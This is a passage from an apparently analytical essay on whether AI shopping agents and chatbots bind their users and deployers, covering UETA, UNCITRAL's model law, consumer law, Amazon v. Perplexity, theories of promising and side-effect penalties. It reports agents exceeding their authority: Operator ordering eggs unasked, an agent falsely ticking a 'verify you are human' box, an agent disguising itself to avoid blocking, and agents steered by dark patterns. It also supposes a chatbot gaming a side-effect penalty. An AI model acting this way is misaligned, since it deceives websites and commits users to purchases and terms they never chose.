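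Arbitration clauses are a special case in the United States. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), two women had used powers of attorney to sign arbitration agreements when relatives entered a nursing home. Kentucky's highest court refused to enforce the agreements because the powers of attorney did not expressly mention giving up the right to a jury. The US Supreme Court rejected that rule because the Federal Arbitration Act bars states from making arbitration agreements harder to enter than other contracts. A judge therefore could not hold that AI agents need explicit permission for arbitration clauses in particular, but could still ask, under general principles, whether an instruction to buy a filter covers side agreements of any kind.

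The subscription faces a different obstacle, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. This federal statute requires an online seller to obtain a consumer's "express informed consent" before charging for a subscription that renews automatically. The agent's tick was express enough, but it is doubtful that a consumer who knew nothing about the subscription gave informed consent.

### Statutes on automated contracts

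The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute adopted by every US state except New York, addresses part of this problem. Section 14, as enacted in Minnesota and reproduced in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, covers contracts between "electronic agents". These are programs that act without a person reviewing each step, so the term fits an AI shopping agent. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" their actions or reviewed the resulting terms.

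In the filter example, the user's agent and the shop's checkout program could therefore make a contract without any person being aware of it at the time. The user cannot escape the contract simply because nobody read the terms. But the section only establishes that a contract may arise this way. Its last paragraph leaves the contract's terms to "the substantive law applicable to it", so the user can still argue that the arbitration clause or the subscription never became part of the contract.

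The federal E-SIGN Act, passed in 2000, similarly bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Whether the contract binds that person depends largely on that condition, but the Act does not specify when it is met.

In UETA's official commentary, the drafters went further and wrote that the actions of machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine", and that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Proskauer objects that this assumes a single intention behind both programming and use. A car maker that automated its parts orders in 1999 might well have set the rules itself, but the user of an AI agent types a sentence, which a system built by another company interprets. That company might even design the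 agent to favour a retailer that charges the user more.

Proskauer applies the rule to several hypothetical mistakes. A user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium dog food", and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. Another user asks for running shoes under $100, and the agent buys a pair from Britain for £250. In both cases, UETA seems to make the user responsible to the seller. The user would then have to seek compensation from the agent's provider, whose terms may exclude it. UETA's separate rule on correcting errors helps in some cases. The shoe seller has done nothing wrong and cannot have known about the $100 limit. The dog-food seller is in a weaker position, because an employee who looked at the order might have suspected a mistake.

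The most developed international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' commission on trade law adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 5 resembles section 14 of UETA in that the lack of human review is not by itself a reason to refuse to enforce a contract. Under Article 7, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not enough to change that attribution.

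According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its operation, and who benefited from the action. The user of a shopping agent gave the instruction and receives the filter, so the purchase would almost certainly count as theirs, although the provider has far more control over how the agent works. The user need not have known about the individual steps.

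Article 8, the optional rule under which Bakke would not get the Tahoe for one dollar, softens this result. It protects deployers from actions they could not reasonably have expected, provided the other side should have realised that the deployer did not expect them. According to UNCITRAL's guide, a party can use the article against particular terms as well as against a whole contract. The user could therefore keep the filter and reject the subscription.

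Both conditions must be met, and the second is difficult to meet. The user could reasonably say that they never expected a subscription, but a shop that thinks a person ticked the box has no reason to suspect that the buyer is unaware of it. The argument is stronger if the agent identified itself as software, because the shop then knew that a human might not have seen the page. An agent that disguises itself as a person to avoid being blocked may therefore weaken its user's defence.

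According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, legislation of this kind will probably take time. The Institute and UNCITRAL are drafting standard clauses that companies can put into their contracts in the meantime. These clauses are for dealings between businesses, so they would not help the buyer of a water filter.

### Terms the consumer never saw, in Britain and the EU

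The arbitration clause would threaten a British user much less, whether the user or the agent ticked the box. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitration clause in a consumer contract is automatically unfair for money claims of £5,000 or less, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms lists clauses that force consumers into arbitration among terms that may be unfair, and national judges decide each case.

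The same list includes terms that irrevocably bind consumers who had "no real opportunity of becoming acquainted" with them before the contract. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has almost identical wording. A user whose agent accepted the terms might argue that they had no such opportunity. The shop would reply that its terms were a click away and that the user passed up the chance to read them by sending an agent. The shop probably has the better argument, because the wording concerns whether the user could have read the terms, not whether they did. The user's argument is stronger if the purchase took place inside the agent's chat window and no human could easily have reached the terms.

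English courts can also hold customers to terms they have not read. In *Parker-Grennan v. Camelot* (2024), a woman playing an online lottery game saw an animation that appeared to show a £1 million win, but the operator's computer had recorded a prize of £10. The Court of Appeal held that the game's terms were part of her contract because she had clicked to accept them and could have read them through links. A business must do more to draw attention to unusual or onerous terms.

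What extra attention means is unclear when the reader is software. Bold red type is useful because people skim. An agent can process forty pages of small print as easily as a headline, but it may never mention any of it to the user. If a judge treated the agent's reading as the user's, small print would bind people who shop through agents more than people who shop for themselves.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 has more specific rules on payment. An order button must make clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay, or the consumer is not bound. Paid extras need the consumer's express consent, and a pre-ticked box does not count. Britain has equivalent rules. If an agent leaves a pre-ticked insurance box ticked, the user can recover the money, as could a shopper who overlooked the box. If the agent ticked the box itself, the user has a weaker case because the trader did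 what the directive required. Legislators meant the button's label to warn a person at the last moment, but it does not do so when an agent presses the button.

Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, gives an account of European law that favors users more than UETA does. She starts from the law of representation, under which an agent's acceptance binds the user only within the authority the user gave, unless the seller can rely on apparent authority. The user who set a $100 limit would then not owe £250 for the shoes just because the agent ordered them. She also thinks judges should keep measuring fairness by what an ordinary human consumer would understand, without expecting more of people who have an AI assistant.

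A different view of authority from hers is also possible in Europe. The 2012 German ruling on an online flight booking treated a computer's declaration as that of the company using it. On that reasoning, the order for the shoes is the user's own declaration, and the spending limit matters only if the seller knew of it or the law of mistake lets the user undo the contract. On either view, UNCITRAL's Model Law would leave consumer protection laws in place.

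### Earlier bots and website terms

Automated programs encountered website terms long before they could make purchases. Lawyers often cite two American disputes as authority that a bot can accept terms for its owner, but neither quite establishes that.

In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the bot's owner knew the terms. Register.com sold internet domain names and had to let the public look up who owned them. Verio, which sold website services, used a bot to query this ownership database every day to find new customers. Each answer came with a statement that anyone submitting a query agreed not to use the data for certain kinds of mass marketing. Verio argued that it could not have accepted terms it received only after the data.

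The federal appeals court in New York rejected this. The judges compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price only after biting into it. The visitor might honestly claim not to have known the first time that the apples cost money, but not after coming back daily. Verio admitted that it knew Register.com's terms, and it was bound by them because its people kept taking the data anyway. The court did not have to decide whether a program could agree to terms that no human had seen.

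*Internet Archive v. Shell* (2007) came closer to that question. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, uses crawlers, programs that automatically copy web pages, and they had repeatedly copied Suzanne Shell's website. A notice on the site stated that anyone who copied its contents entered a contract and owed her money. Shell demanded $100,000. The Archive replied that no person there had known of the notice or agreed to it.

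In February 2007 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed several of Shell's claims but allowed the contract claim to continue. He left open whether the crawler had accepted any terms because the parties had not yet produced evidence, and they settled in April. The case shows only that a claim of this kind can survive an early challenge.

The filter purchase differs from Verio's conduct because the user has never dealt with the shop before and knows nothing of its terms. If the agent bought from the shop every month and the user received a receipt linking to the terms each time, the user would look more and more like Verio. Even on a first purchase, though, the agent's tick is a clearer act of acceptance than anything Verio's program or the Archive's crawler did, since neither pressed a button marked "I agree".

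### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important ruling so far on shopping agents came in a computer hacking case. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the Assistant send an identifying label that would have let Amazon detect and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

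On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She reasoned that Perplexity had probably broken the law by entering Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop, even though its users had given permission (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out and to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The injunction never took effect because of stays during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026), although some reports say it kept the Assistant out of Amazon.

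A panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. The hacking statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon. When a user asks Comet's Assistant for a product, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user was accessing Amazon with its help, so Amazon was unlikely to win.

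On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, FindLaw (2026) reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court, because an appeal over a preliminary injunction decides only who is likely to win.

The result on access does not settle whether a shop's terms bind the user. Shops will surely argue that a user who enters the shop with the help of a tool presumably also ticks the box with its help, and so is bound. That argument is consistent with UETA. But the judges used "access" to mean entering a computer system, and people can enter a website without agreeing to anything or agree to terms without entering one. Knowing who entered does not show whether that person had fair notice of an arbitration clause.

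The facts did not raise the issue either. Comet's users were shopping through their own Amazon accounts, so they had presumably accepted Amazon's terms themselves when opening them. The dispute was between two companies, and nobody asked the judges to enforce any term against a shopper. The panel also expressly disclaimed any "new legal regime governing agentic AI", and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that it left contract and tort claims open. Even under the hacking statute, the result might be different for an agent that ran on its provider's servers and contacted shops directly.

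The ruling may increase the legal risk for users. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asked what the decision means for those users if Perplexity is not liable. A shop could forbid AI agents in its terms and then treat each order an agent makes as a breach of contract by the customer, even if the customer had never read the terms.

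An earlier dispute shows that the hacking and contract questions can have different answers. The data company hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that it had probably not broken the hacking statute. Later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The parties then agreed to a judgment that awarded LinkedIn $500,000 and permanently barred hiQ's practices.

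No court appears to have held that a user was bound by terms a language-model agent accepted. The Ninth Circuit panel wrote in August 2026 that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. A ruling in a small-claims court or a private arbitration could easily have gone unnoticed, and many American consumer disputes over such terms would end up in arbitration.

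### Purchases nobody asked for

An agent can also buy something its user only asked it to find. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had not asked it to buy them, but Operator ordered a dozen through the grocery delivery service Instacart for $31.43, including delivery and other charges. OpenAI had designed the agent to ask for confirmation before any purchase and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

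Fowler's instruction contained no decision to buy, so it is hard to find assent in it. Instacart couldn't have known that, because it received a normal-looking order from his account. Nobody appears to have sued over the eggs, but if UETA's commentary is right that machines bind the people who use them, Fowler probably owed Instacart the money and had a complaint against OpenAI. If Rida is right instead, Operator had exceeded its authority, and Instacart would have to show that Fowler had made it appear authorised, perhaps by giving it access to his account.

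Agents also agree to things without spending money. Microsoft's documentation for Magentic-One (2024), an experimental system in which several agents share a task, warns that agents may occasionally accept cookie agreements "without human involvement". A cookie agreement lets a website track its visitor, so the agent is giving permission that was the user's to give. In July 2025 a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent posted screenshots in which the agent ticked a box to verify that it was human, explaining that the step was necessary to prove it was not a bot. The agent made a false statement while acting for the user, though the tick created no contract.

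Isolated incidents don't show how often this happens. The most relevant experiments concern dark patterns, website designs such as pre-ticked extras and misleading buttons that steer people into choices they did not intend.

In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) built imitation shops, news sites and streaming services on which they could switch individual dark patterns on and off. They tested six web agents with three language models. When a site contained a single dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

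*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks, 100 from real websites and 600 from generated ones. Dark patterns steered leading agents to the unwanted outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. A plausible explanation is that a more capable agent is better at following whatever path the page lays out. Neither warnings in the prompt nor a second model acting as a guard reliably solved the problem.

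Guo and colleagues reached a less lopsided result in *SusBench* (2025). They inserted nine kinds of dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites and gave 313 tasks to five agents, with 29 human participants for comparison. People and agents both resisted the more blatant tricks but were especially vulnerable to preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information, which are the designs most likely to produce an unwanted subscription or insurance policy.

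The researchers put a deliberate trap in each test, so the percentages don't estimate what happens on an ordinary shopping trip. The agents they tested were from 2025, and current ones may do better or worse. The experiments also didn't isolate how often agents tick "I agree", but that rate would mean little, since an agent has to tick a compulsory box to finish the purchase its user asked for. A more useful test would be to put an unusual term behind the box, such as a new filter every three months, and count how often the agent stops to ask.

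## Making a commitment and incurring a liability: which of the two the AI systems did

Someone who agrees to buy a house owes the price because they committed themselves to paying it, while someone who burns a house down owes compensation without having made any commitment. The arsonist has incurred a liability, in the everyday sense rather than Hohfeld's. The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick used this contrast to open a debate with Joseph Raz, *Voluntary Obligations and Normative Powers* (MacCormick and Raz, 1972). When an AI system writes a false answer, quotes a price or ticks a box, its deployer can end up in either position.

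Raz showed that whether a person intended to incur an obligation does not determine whether it is a commitment or a liability. People sometimes commit an offence because they want the punishment, and sometimes make a contract without realising it. A careless driver who knocks over a cyclist has to pay for the damage. So does a driver who deliberately flattens a proud friend's bicycle to have an excuse to buy them a new one. The second driver wanted the debt but exercised no normative power, because the law makes drivers pay for the sake of the people they hit. Owens, in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, similarly holds that choosing to have an obligation does not make it voluntary. On his account, a voluntary obligation comes from communicating an intention to bind someone by that very communication.

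Raz's own test is whether an act has its legal effect partly because people standardly do such things to bring that effect about. He adds that voluntary obligations have a "content-independent" justification, meaning that the reason to perform comes from how the obligation arose, not from the merits of what the person has to do. A dealership that contracts to pay $27,000 for a $20,000 car owes $27,000, whereas the driver's debt depends on what the bicycle was worth.

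### Why promises bind

Raz holds that promises bind because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves and give others rights when they wish. He later described the benefit as greater control over one's life, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes. A person who can make a binding promise can get others to cooperate with and depend on them.

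MacCormick thought that promises bind because the person promising knowingly leads someone else to depend on him. He imagined a swimmer, Jones, on a beach with the tide coming in. Macdonald lowers a rope from the cliff, and Jones waits for it, losing his last chance to run to safety. Macdonald now has to hold the rope until Jones reaches the top, even if no social rule treats lowering a rope as a promise, because he knowingly led Jones to depend on him.

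Raz replied with two examples, one of encouraging reliance without promising and one of promising while discouraging reliance. In the first, Harry tells John that he will almost certainly offer him a lift tomorrow and that John would be wise to count on it, but adds that he is promising nothing. In the second, Colin promises David a million pounds on his 21st birthday and begs David to live until then as if Colin had not.

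The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's rival account handles cases like Colin's better because it depends on assurance and does not require the other person to act. He thought a promise to help at ten o'clock amounts to saying "I will be there at ten o'clock to help you. Trust me" (quoted in van Roojen, *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*). Under his Principle F, roughly, people must do what they have deliberately led someone to expect if they knew that person wanted assurance, they meant to provide it, and both sides understood this, unless the other person releases them or a special justification excuses them. A friend who promises to keep your embarrassing secret wrongs you by telling it, even if you did nothing differently because of the promise.

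Murphy points out that Scanlon's account of promising does not use a normative power. In that account, the obligation comes from successfully assuring someone, so promising belongs with other ways of creating expectations.

Critics say that Scanlon's account is circular, because the promisor's obligation depends on the other person's expectation of performance, which itself depends on the obligation. Kolodny and Wallace try to avoid this by giving the other person an independent reason for trust, an existing social practice of keeping promises. Van Roojen thinks Scanlon doesn't need this addition, because the expectation and the obligation can arise together. The practice-based answer is plausible for dealings with companies, since customers trust a quoted price mostly because businesses usually honour their quotes.

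Scanlon's account is harder to apply to generated text than Raz's. His Principle F requires somebody to know that the listener wants assurance and to aim at providing it. A company's managers may have that aim for customers in general, but when a language model invents a refund, nobody was trying to assure anyone of that refund. If the company owes something, Scanlon would have to explain why with a different principle, one about carelessness.

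### Where the cases fall

The Air Canada chatbot's answer produced a liability, because the law made the airline pay to protect customers from careless information. If the chatbot had added, "This is not a promise," that would have defeated a claim that the airline had made a promise, but Moffatt could still have relied on the answer as a description of the airline's policy.

If Quinn's first message to Giacomelli was an offer from the dealership, the dealership exercised a power when Quinn sent it, even though Giacomelli never accepted. His eventual sale is an easier case, because people at the dealership knowingly committed to it.

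The difference affects what a correction can achieve. A company that misleads a customer can usually prevent any liability by telling the truth before the customer acts, but it can't undo a contract by phoning the customer a minute after making it.

When an AI agent buys the water filter, the user exercises a power through an instrument, much as someone does by posting an order form. The user wanted to buy a filter and knew that buying means owing the price. The subscription is less clearly a commitment because the user never decided to take one out, and the eggs that Operator ordered without being asked are even less clearly one. If the law made Fowler pay for the eggs, the main reason would be to protect Instacart, which makes the obligation look more like a liability.

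Ticking a box is otherwise an ideal way to exercise a legal power. Raz observed that people usually exercise such powers by acts, such as signing, that have almost no other consequences. People therefore have little other reason to sign a contract. But an AI agent may tick "I agree" because the next page won't load otherwise. People do this too, though they generally know what such boxes are for. If most ticks eventually came from software trying to reach the next page, it would be harder to say that the standard reason for ticking a box is to be bound.

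### The argument from missing intention

A simple argument suggests that AI systems cannot exercise normative powers at all:

1. Exercising a normative power requires communicating an intention to change rights or duties by that very act.
2. Nobody can communicate an intention that they do not have.
3. An AI system has no intention to change anyone's rights or duties.
4. Therefore, an AI system cannot exercise a normative power.

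Many philosophers accept the first premise, according to *Normative powers without conventions*. The premise also follows from Raz's later definition of promising, which Gary Watson's *Promises, reasons, and normative powers* (2010) adopts.

An example in *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) gives some support to the second premise. Someone who says "I promise to visit you" while asleep has not made a promise, even though the words are correct.

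The third premise is open to challenge. Green and Michel argue that acts such as asserting require only objectives, which are less demanding than intentions and don't require consciousness. In their view, a machine would have an objective if it represented how the world should change and was internally complex enough to possess the relevant concepts and draw inferences with them. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) goes further, arguing in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that some AI systems could hold commitments and be accountable for their own actions.

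However, rejecting the third premise would not by itself get a customer paid. People can bind themselves by intending to, but they can bind a car dealership only if it has given them authority or appears to have done so. Even if Quinn had the same intentions as a human salesperson, Giacomelli would still need to show that the dealership had given Quinn that authority or appeared to.

The argument is a problem for customers only if we also assume that no human intended the particular message or click either. In that case, nobody exercised a power to make a commitment, so any debt must be a liability. The Hangzhou judges reasoned partly this way about the 100,000 yuan.

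### A parrot, a vending machine and a clerk

One reply is that an apparent intention is enough. Judges apply that standard to contracts, and Raz applied it to promises in 1972. He wrote that people make a promise if their behaviour "can reasonably be taken to indicate" an intention to bind themselves, whether or not they have it. This reply rejects the second premise. It would also let people keep trusting emailed job offers even though, as Cousens notes in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, they can no longer be confident that a person wrote them.

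But an appearance of agreement should bind a party only if it can be traced to that party. When an auctioneer calls "sold", the word transfers ownership because the law lets auctioneers sell on an owner's behalf. If a stranger's parrot squawks "sold" after a low bid, nobody has sold anything, and anyone who can see the parrot knows it. If a curtain hides the parrot, the bidder may reasonably believe that the auctioneer spoke, but it would still be odd to hold the auction house to a sale.

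The result changes if the auction house trained the parrot and has used its squawk to close sales for years. The squawk is then the house's signal, as a hammer would be. If the parrot squawks too early and the bidder has no way of knowing, the bidder has a good claim, because the house chose the signal and taught its customers to rely on it. Raz thought social convention largely determines which acts express an intention to be bound, so the practices of a company and its industry can turn a chatbot's message into a commitment.

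This leads to the second reply, that the power belongs to the deployer. A vending machine has no intentions, and its owner may be asleep when it sells a drink, but the owner decided in advance to sell those drinks at those prices to anyone who paid. That earlier intention covers each sale, so the added premise about human intentions is false for vending machines and for a chatbot that passes on prices a manager has approved.

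Raz's distinction between causing a change in duties and making it oneself suggests an objection. Someone who bullies another person into promising causes a promise, but only the bullied person makes it. Perhaps a deployer likewise only causes its chatbot to generate an offer. The comparison is imperfect, because the bullied person has their own power to promise and a chatbot doesn't. But the lack of another promisor doesn't prove that the deployer made the promise. That still requires showing that the message fell within what the deployer set the system up to do.

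Löhr raises a related doubt in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Löhr accepts that a customer who orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa is dealing with Amazon, but imagines a future version that keeps learning from its owner, "promises" to buy a new product on release, and then fails to buy it. Löhr thinks nobody is answerable for the broken promise, because nobody at Amazon could have predicted or controlled it. That may be right about a household assistant, whose owner is the deployer and whose mistakes look more like product failures. It is less convincing about Quinn, which the dealership used to tell customers what it would pay.

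A third reply relies on general consent. Raz thought consent requires less than promising does, according to the online summary *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*. A person can enter a park just to enjoy it and still consent to its posted rules, so long as they believe entering binds them to those rules. A company might likewise install a sales chatbot to save on staff, knowing its quotes will bind the company. A user who tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked knows it will spend their money. Neither the company nor the user has to approve each output to give this kind of consent.

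General consent still has limits. Visitors to the park do not consent to an unposted rule that no one would expect. The filter buyer consented to a purchase on ordinary terms, not to every box the agent might tick. By its own account of Quinn's job, BMW Toronto consented to Quinn relaying prices but not inventing them.

A shop clerk who offers a discount that the shop has secretly forbidden can still bind the shop, since apparent authority may be enough. The dealership may likewise be bound by an offer it did not authorize its chatbot to make. Raz noted that agents often hold powers that they have a duty to their principal not to use. A clerk who breaks that duty gets into trouble with the shop, but the breach does not cancel the customer's contract.

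The clerk, however, intended to offer the discount, and a vending machine, though it has no intentions, sells on terms its owner chose. A language-model chatbot may have no intentions and can produce terms that nobody chose. Neither comparison covers that combination, so the argument from missing intention still has some force.

Raz's test applies to types of act. Businesses normally send a customer a firm price when they want to make a deal. A believable price from an official sales chatbot is an act of that type, so it can count as an exercise of the deployer's power even if the particular figure was an accident. The law may also enforce the price to protect the customer, but Raz required only that enabling people to bind themselves be *one* of the reasons for enforcement. Companies don't normally offer 100,000 yuan for an error in a free answer about a university campus. If a court ever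 enforced such a promise, it would have to do so almost entirely to protect the person who believed it, and the company would be closer to the careless driver than to the house buyer.

### What a company owes when the law requires nothing

Suppose a chatbot misleads a customer who has no legal claim, perhaps because the contract excludes liability. The company may still owe the customer something morally, even though it made no promise.

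Several of Scanlon's principles apply even when no one has made a promise. Principle M, reproduced in Lee's *Scanlon's Principle M*, forbids getting people to act by leading them to expect something in return that one has no intention of doing. It covers a company that knowingly leaves a false refund offer on its chatbot, but not an honest mistake. Two further principles cover carelessness. One requires people to take due care not to create false expectations that could cause others significant loss. The other requires people who have carelessly created such an expectation to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Pomona College's course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explain that a person can satisfy principles of this kind by giving a warning or paying compensation. Only Principle F requires them to do what the other person expected.

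By that standard, BMW Toronto did most of what it owed when its representative phoned Giacomelli within moments. If there was no contract, buying the car at Quinn's price was generous. Air Canada did not correct the mistake before Moffatt had paid for both flights, so a warning was no longer enough, and a $200 coupon was well below the loss the tribunal later found.

Air Canada's promise to update the chatbot could protect only future customers. If other bereaved passengers had received the same answer, the airline had a moral reason to find them and tell them it was wrong, even though most would never have brought a claim. It also owed them an explanation and an apology. Raz argued that a man who locks someone up owes his victim both, as well as release.

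The case is harder when a company chose and tested its chatbot carefully and still misled someone. Scanlon's principles about carelessness do not apply, and MacCormick thought that reliance alone creates no obligation. In his example, a student applies to a university to work with Dr Jekyll, who does not know this and owes the student nothing when he takes a job elsewhere.

A company with a chatbot is not quite as innocent as Jekyll, because it invited the questions and saved money by letting software answer them. The company should at least correct a false answer as soon as it learns of the error. There is a reasonable case that it should also cover a modest loss, since the company, not the customer, chose to take the risk. That case is weaker when the company gave a clear warning, and weaker still for someone like the Hangzhou user, who disputed the false answer almost immediately.

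These duties are owed to particular people. According to Van Roojen, one strength of Scanlon's account is that it explains why, when an assurance fails, the person who received it has a complaint that outsiders do not share. A company that pays only the customer who went to a journalist has done nothing for the others who believed the same answer.

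## Whether measures of side effects register an obligation

If other bereaved passengers believed the Air Canada chatbot, the airline may owe them money that it has not recorded in its accounts. To train a chatbot not to create such debts, developers would need a way to measure them. AI researchers have long tried to measure *side effects*, the changes an AI system causes that its task did not require. Their usual examples are physical, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. An unplanned debt may also be a side effect. It would be a *normative* side effect, meaning a change in rights, duties or permissions.

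### The argument

The argument that chatbots have had normative side effects runs as follows:

1. A chatbot's sentence changed what its deployer owed.
2. The chatbot's task did not call for that change.
3. The same sentence from a system without standing would have changed nothing for that deployer.
4. Therefore, some side effects depend on rules and status, and nobody can read them off the physical event alone.

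"Standing" here means a position, such as being an airline's official chatbot, that gives words a force they would otherwise lack.

The Air Canada case supports premise 1 only with a qualification. Rivers required reliance and loss as well as a false statement, so Air Canada owed Moffatt nothing for the chatbot's statement until Moffatt relied on it and paid full fare. The case of the clinic in Hamm supports the premise without this qualification. Unfair-competition law requires neither reliance nor loss, so the chatbot's false answers were enough to give a consumer association a claim against the clinic.

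Premise 2 looks safe, since Air Canada put its chatbot on the website to explain its refund policy, not to extend it. The debt is also distinct from the chatbot's error, because the airline would have owed nothing to a visitor who got the same wrong answer but never booked. The error itself could be called a failed task rather than a side effect. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written guidelines for its models, lists avoiding factual errors and controlling side effects as separate ways to limit the damage from mistakes (OpenAI 2025).

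For premise 3, suppose a travel blogger's chatbot had displayed the sentence about 90 days. Air Canada would not have owed Moffatt anything, although the blogger might have owed him something. The blogger's chatbot has no authority to speak for the airline, however well it imitates the airline's style.

Standing also matters when someone tries to cancel a promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, simulated office chats in which an AI assistant promises a team member, say Alice, that it will book a room. Someone then tells the assistant not to bother. If the message came from Alice or someone she named to decide for her, the assistant is released from the promise. If it came from another colleague, the promise stands, and even Alice's manager cannot cancel it by rank alone.

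*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulates complaint handling. Its instructions for the simulated customer count any clear promise by the service agent as a company commitment. The simulation needed this explicit rule because the agent's words alone would not have settled whether the company was committed.

Rules can also make a change irreversible. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a user asks an AI agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The user loses a right when the refund period ends, even though nothing physical happens to the ticket.

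Obligations can still depend on the physical world, and physical side effects depend on rules to some extent too, since whether breaking a vase wrongs anyone depends on who owns it. But the vase is broken whoever owns it, whereas a debt cannot exist without the relevant rules.

### Relative reachability

The best-known measures of side effects come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A designer may forget to make the reward discourage some kinds of damage, such as breaking a vase. A side-effect penalty is meant to cover such omissions by reducing the reward in proportion to how much the system changes its surroundings or its future options.

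Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a penalty that would stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds but still let it break eggs for an omelette. In their scheme, the system receives

r − β × d(current; baseline),

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state of the world is from a baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Breaking the eggs is worth the penalty because the omelette earns a large reward.

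They based d on reachability. R(x; y) is 1 if x and y are the same state. Otherwise, in a world without chance, it is the discount factor multiplied by itself once for each extra step on the shortest route from x to y, or 0 if no route exists. A state one step away therefore scores 0.9 if the discount factor is 0.9, and a state two steps away scores 0.81. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

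d(current; baseline) = average over states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

The "max" means that only losses count.

An airline's dealings with one customer can serve as an example. In state A the customer has no claim, in B the customer has an unpaid claim, and in C the airline has paid. If the chatbot does nothing, the airline stays in A. From there B is one step away, because the chatbot could make a false promise, and C is two steps away. If the chatbot makes the promise, the airline moves to B and has no route back to A, since a debtor cannot ordinarily cancel a debt alone. (To keep the example small, the promise creates the claim at once.) With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

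| State to reach | From A, without the promise | From B, after the promise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no claim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: claim open | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C: claim paid | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The average loss is 1/3, so the penalty registers the obligation before any money moves.

Now suppose the designer's model records only whether the airline has paid. A and B become a single state, "not paid", so the promise leads to the same state as inaction and the penalty is 0. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a version for delayed effects, which compares how the world would develop from each state if the system then did nothing. This version would not help either, because a model with one state for both situations makes the same forecast for both.

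Even if the model tracks states A, B and C separately for each customer, the penalty is a poor measure of how much a company owes. Suppose we leave out the discount. Before any promise, the airline can reach every combination of states. The first false promise makes a third of them unreachable, for a penalty of 1/3. The second removes a third of what remains, for a penalty of 2/9. The penalty for the tenth is below 0.01, although the tenth customer's claim is worth as much as the first's.

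The penalty also depends on what other people would do. If the customer would give up the claim when asked, A is one step from B and the penalty drops from 1/3 to about 0.03, even though the airline still owes the money until the customer agrees.

The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, and the vase therefore broke, the robot may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A chatbot under such a penalty could please a customer with a promise, collect its reward, and then press the customer to give up the claim. If the baseline is the starting state, a robot has a reason to prevent changes that people make, such as a diner eating sushi. A sales chatbot might discourage customers from accepting the company's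 genuine offers for the same reason. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems.

### Attainable utility preservation

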